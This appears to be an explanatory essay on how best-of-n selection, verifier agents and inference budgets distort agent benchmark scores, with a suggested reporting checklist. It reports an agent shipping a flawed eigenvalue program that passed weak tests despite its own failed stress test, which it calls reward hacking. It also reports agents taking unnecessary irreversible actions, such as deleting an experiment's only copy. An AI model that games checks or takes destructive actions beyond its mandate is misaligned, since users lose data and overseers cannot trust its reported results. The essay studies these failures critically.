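| Agent-as-a-Verifier with GPT-5.6 Luna | 80 | 30 |
| Perfect verifier | 86 | 36 |

With the same underlying model, Agent-as-a-Verifier leads by six tasks, which is 7 points on the whole benchmark but 17 points on the mixed pools.

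The comparison still favors the new method in two ways. First, Sun and colleagues count a task as a success whenever a passing run is among those ranked first, even if failing runs tie with it. If all five runs were "verified" and only one had passed, the task would count as a success, although a system that had to submit one of them at random would be right only 20% of the time. Ties are likely with so few verdicts, so Agent-as-a-Verifier would get at most 30 tasks right on average if it broke ties at random. Second, GPT-5.6 Luna doesn't provide the probabilities of its possible grades, so LLM-as-a-Verifier had to use whole-number grades and lost the averaging that distinguishes it from an ordinary judge. DeepSeek-V4-Flash does provide them, and against that version the lead shrinks to about two tasks.

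These counts also aren't enough to calculate headroom recovered. Each mixed pool contains between one and four passing runs, so picking a run at random would score between 64% and 89%. The selector would have done very well if pass@1 were near the bottom of that range, but would have added almost nothing if it were near the top.

In two of the six misses, the verifier approved a failing run because it checked the result against files that the agent had altered. In two others, it rejected the only passing run after reading one clause of the task too literally. In the remaining two, it couldn't run the decisive checks, one of which required an image-recognition model that wouldn't run in the test environment.

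### A program that passed without meeting the condition

All these scores are also reliable only if the benchmark grades answers correctly, and weak tests make that doubtful. Agent-as-a-Verifier found a case where the benchmark's grade was wrong.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor. The task was to write a program that finds the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix, with its eigenvector, faster than a standard library. The instructions required the matrix times the vector to equal the eigenvalue times the vector, up to rounding. One run produced a program with a shortcut for two-by-two matrices. Part of the shortcut subtracts the top-left entry from the eigenvalue.

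This works in exact arithmetic. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a matrix on which the program fails. Both entries in its top row are −5.4 × 10²³, and the bottom row is −0.53 and 0.93. The eigenvalue differs from the top-left entry by less than one. But neighbouring numbers of that size in the computer's format are about 67 million apart, so subtracting one from the other gives exactly zero, and the program returns the vector (−1, 0). The second entry of the matrix times this vector is 0.53, while the second entry of the eigenvalue times the vector is 0, so the result fails the stated condition. The standard library handles the same matrix correctly.

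The benchmark gave the program full reward. The benchmark's correctness tests restart the random number generator each time, so they always use the same single matrix for each size, with ordinary entries. The speed test generates 100 more matrices per size but never checks the answers.

Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. The agent delivered the shortcut even though its own stress test had also produced a failure on a matrix of this size. That makes it harder to call this just a numerical bug, although the counterexample is extreme.

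This run counts as a correct candidate, which raises pass@1 and may raise coverage. A selector gets no credit for rejecting it. If the selector instead chooses a sounder program that is too slow for the speed test, it fails the task. The benchmark's mistakes therefore limit how well a careful verifier can score.

### Reliability and side effects

The same 445 runs show how much a single score can hide about reliability. At least one run passed on 97% of the tasks, but all five runs passed on only 56%. The agent nearly always succeeds if the user can check the results and try again, but a user who delegates a task and walks away can't rely on it for almost half of the tasks. Even on the 50 tasks with five passes, the agent may be unreliable, since an agent with a success rate of only 55% would pass five times in a row 5% of the time.

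Selection also hides most of what the agent did. With best-of-5, four out of five runs never reach the user, and whatever went wrong in them doesn't affect the score. Rahman and colleagues examined 2,518 agent runs for unsafe actions and found 65, none of them necessary for the task and three-quarters of them irreversible. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The benchmark scored that run as solved. Between 3 and 14 solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two judge models assessed them.

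Sixty-five unsafe actions in 2,518 runs is about one per 39 runs. If they were spread evenly, five runs on a task would include at least one unsafe action 12% of the time. In a test environment, these actions do no lasting damage because the environment is deleted afterwards. On a company's own servers, the damage would remain even if the selector chose a harmless run.

To report what the score leaves out, a developer has to examine the rejected runs as well as the chosen ones. A keyword search isn't enough, since it missed 77% of the unsafe actions. Final states are also a poor guide, because the last step looked correct in more than four-fifths of the failed software and computer-use runs.

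### The cost of choosing

Checking an answer can take longer than generating it. Sun and colleagues' agent took about three minutes and two cents per run, but their verifier took tens of minutes to assess each run. If each assessment takes 30 minutes, assessing five candidates takes as long as generating 50 more.

The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of runs. Five runs make 10 pairs, and twenty make 190. With three criteria and eight repetitions of each, Gemini 2.5 Flash would judge each pair 24 times, so comparing every pair among twenty runs would take 4,560 judgements per task.

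Kwok and colleagues' tournament reduces the number of comparisons needed. In a test with 20 runs per task and weaker agent software, pass@1 was 52.6%. A full comparison took 13,111 pairings and reached 67.4%, while the smallest version of the tournament took 2,570 and reached 65.8%, keeping 89% of the gain with about a fifth of the comparisons. When a score is published without its cost, readers can't see such differences or tell whether a larger model would have done as well for the same money.

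The verifier's choice can vary when the same comparison is repeated. In one case, Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the same two runs 100 times. The task was to speed up a database query without changing its output, and in the failing run the model never checked its result against the original query's output on the unmodified database. The verifier chose the correct run 77 times and the failing run 23 times. Averaging eight judgements makes the choice steadier, but a developer who repeats the whole selection may still get a different score.

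### Tasks without a second try

Unlike a benchmark, an agent at work usually has no answer key and can't reset the environment after every run. Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, looked at what selection can do without an answer key. In their system, SelfSuite, the agent's own model reads the public rules and tool descriptions and writes one to three judges before work begins. If the judges reject an attempt, the agent tries once more. The second attempt replaces the first only if it passes or scores better by a wide margin.

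With GPT-5.5, this did better than the plain agent on two benchmarks, one with simulated customer service and one with simulated phone apps. When Asgari and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, only removing the second attempt reduced accuracy in every repetition. Always choosing the better of the two attempts would have raised accuracy further. So selection can help without any labelled answers, but the gain is limited by how well the model judges its own work, which a score obtained with hidden tests as the selector doesn't measure.

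SelfSuite also relies on being able to discard an attempt. In a simulation, the system can submit the second attempt as if the first had never happened. In a live booking system, the first attempt may already have cancelled a customer's flight or sent an email, so the second starts from a different situation, and no selector can restore the original one. For such work, the relevant figure is pass@1, along with a record of what the failed runs changed.

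A verifier can also contribute to a score from a single submitted run. Sun and colleagues used their verifier to send objections to an agent while it was still working. The agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63, with one run per task, but the runs took about ten times as long. A table that listed this only as a single-run score would be accurate but misleading, because it would leave out the verifier's role.

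### When many attempts are the right measure

For dangerous abilities, the error is the opposite one, because a low pass@1 can make a model seem safer than it is. If a model breaks into a certain kind of system in 2% of its attempts, an attacker with 100 attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

Small tests make it even harder to show that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails all five of its attempts at a task, its success rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% at the same confidence takes about 300 failures in a row. Evaluators therefore have to give the model many attempts, or long ones, before they can say that an ability is absent.

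In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the usual token limits matter. They work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Their main experiment gave six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, far higher limits than published tests normally do. Each run could use 10 million tokens instead of the usual 1 million on FrontierMath, which contains very hard mathematics problems, and 5 million instead of 64,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert questions. When a run grew too long for the model's context window, the model summarised the earlier part and continued.

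Models could also submit up to 999 answers per run. In one version of the test, an external verifier checked each answer and the model received the result. In the other, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved, so it had to judge for itself when it was done. Both versions allowed repeated attempts within one long run, and McFadyen and colleagues also studied spreading the same budget over several shorter runs.

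Accuracy kept rising well past the usual budget limits on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and the institute's cybersecurity tests. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A test with a small budget can therefore understate the newest models the most, which makes it a poor early warning. The best way to use the budget varied by task, with separate runs helping most on questions that needed no tools and least on tasks where the model works in an environment that changes as it acts.

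Which version of the test is realistic depends on the threat. In cybersecurity, an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, so the target often serves as the verifier. The institute's own security tests gave the model this information. Someone designing a dangerous pathogen has no such check at each step, and every failed experiment uses up time and materials, so coverage would exaggerate what that person could achieve.

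Failed attempts can also have consequences for the attacker. Suppose again that each attempt succeeds 2% of the time, and that each failure carries a 5% risk of discovery, which ends the campaign. An attempt then ends in success with probability 0.02 and in discovery with probability 0.98 × 0.05, or 0.049. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance of succeeding before being discovered is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.049), or 29%, while ordinary coverage would approach 100%.

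A danger assessment should therefore give accuracy at both small and large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the large-budget results show what a well-funded group could do, while the small-budget results show what someone with little money could do.

### A minimal report

A developer can replace most of this guesswork with one line of counts: the number of tasks on which none, one, two and so on up to all n candidates were right. Sun and colleagues' pools had 3 tasks with no passing run and 50 with five. Suppose the 36 mixed pools were divided as follows:

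| Passing runs out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 3 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

A reader can calculate from these six numbers that pass@1 is 77.3%, that coverage is 87.4% with two runs and 96.6% with five, and that 36 pools are mixed. A selector that solved 80 of the 89 tasks would have recovered 65% of the headroom. The same counts show how reliable the agent is on each kind of task, which an average cannot show.

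A published score that involves selection should come with at least the following:

| What to report | Details |
|---|---|
| Pass@1 and its spread | The counts above, the margin of error, and each model's own pass@1 if the pool mixes several models |
| n | The number of candidates per task, the token limit for each, and whether later attempts could use the results of earlier ones |
| The selector and its information | The model or tests that chose, what they could see, what they were trained on, and how they broke ties |
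| Coverage | Measured on the same candidates, and labelled as the result of a perfect verifier |
| Accuracy on mixed pools | The number of mixed pools, and how often the selector and a blind pick were right on them |
| Cost | Money, tokens and time, separately for generating and for choosing |

The report should also identify the exact version of the model. The UK AI Security Institute tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and only the newer one completed both of the institute's simulated network attacks.

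Releasing every candidate run with its result is better still. Because Kwok and colleagues did this, two other groups could test new selectors on the same runs, and one of them found that 53 of 89 tasks couldn't be used to distinguish a good selector from a bad one.
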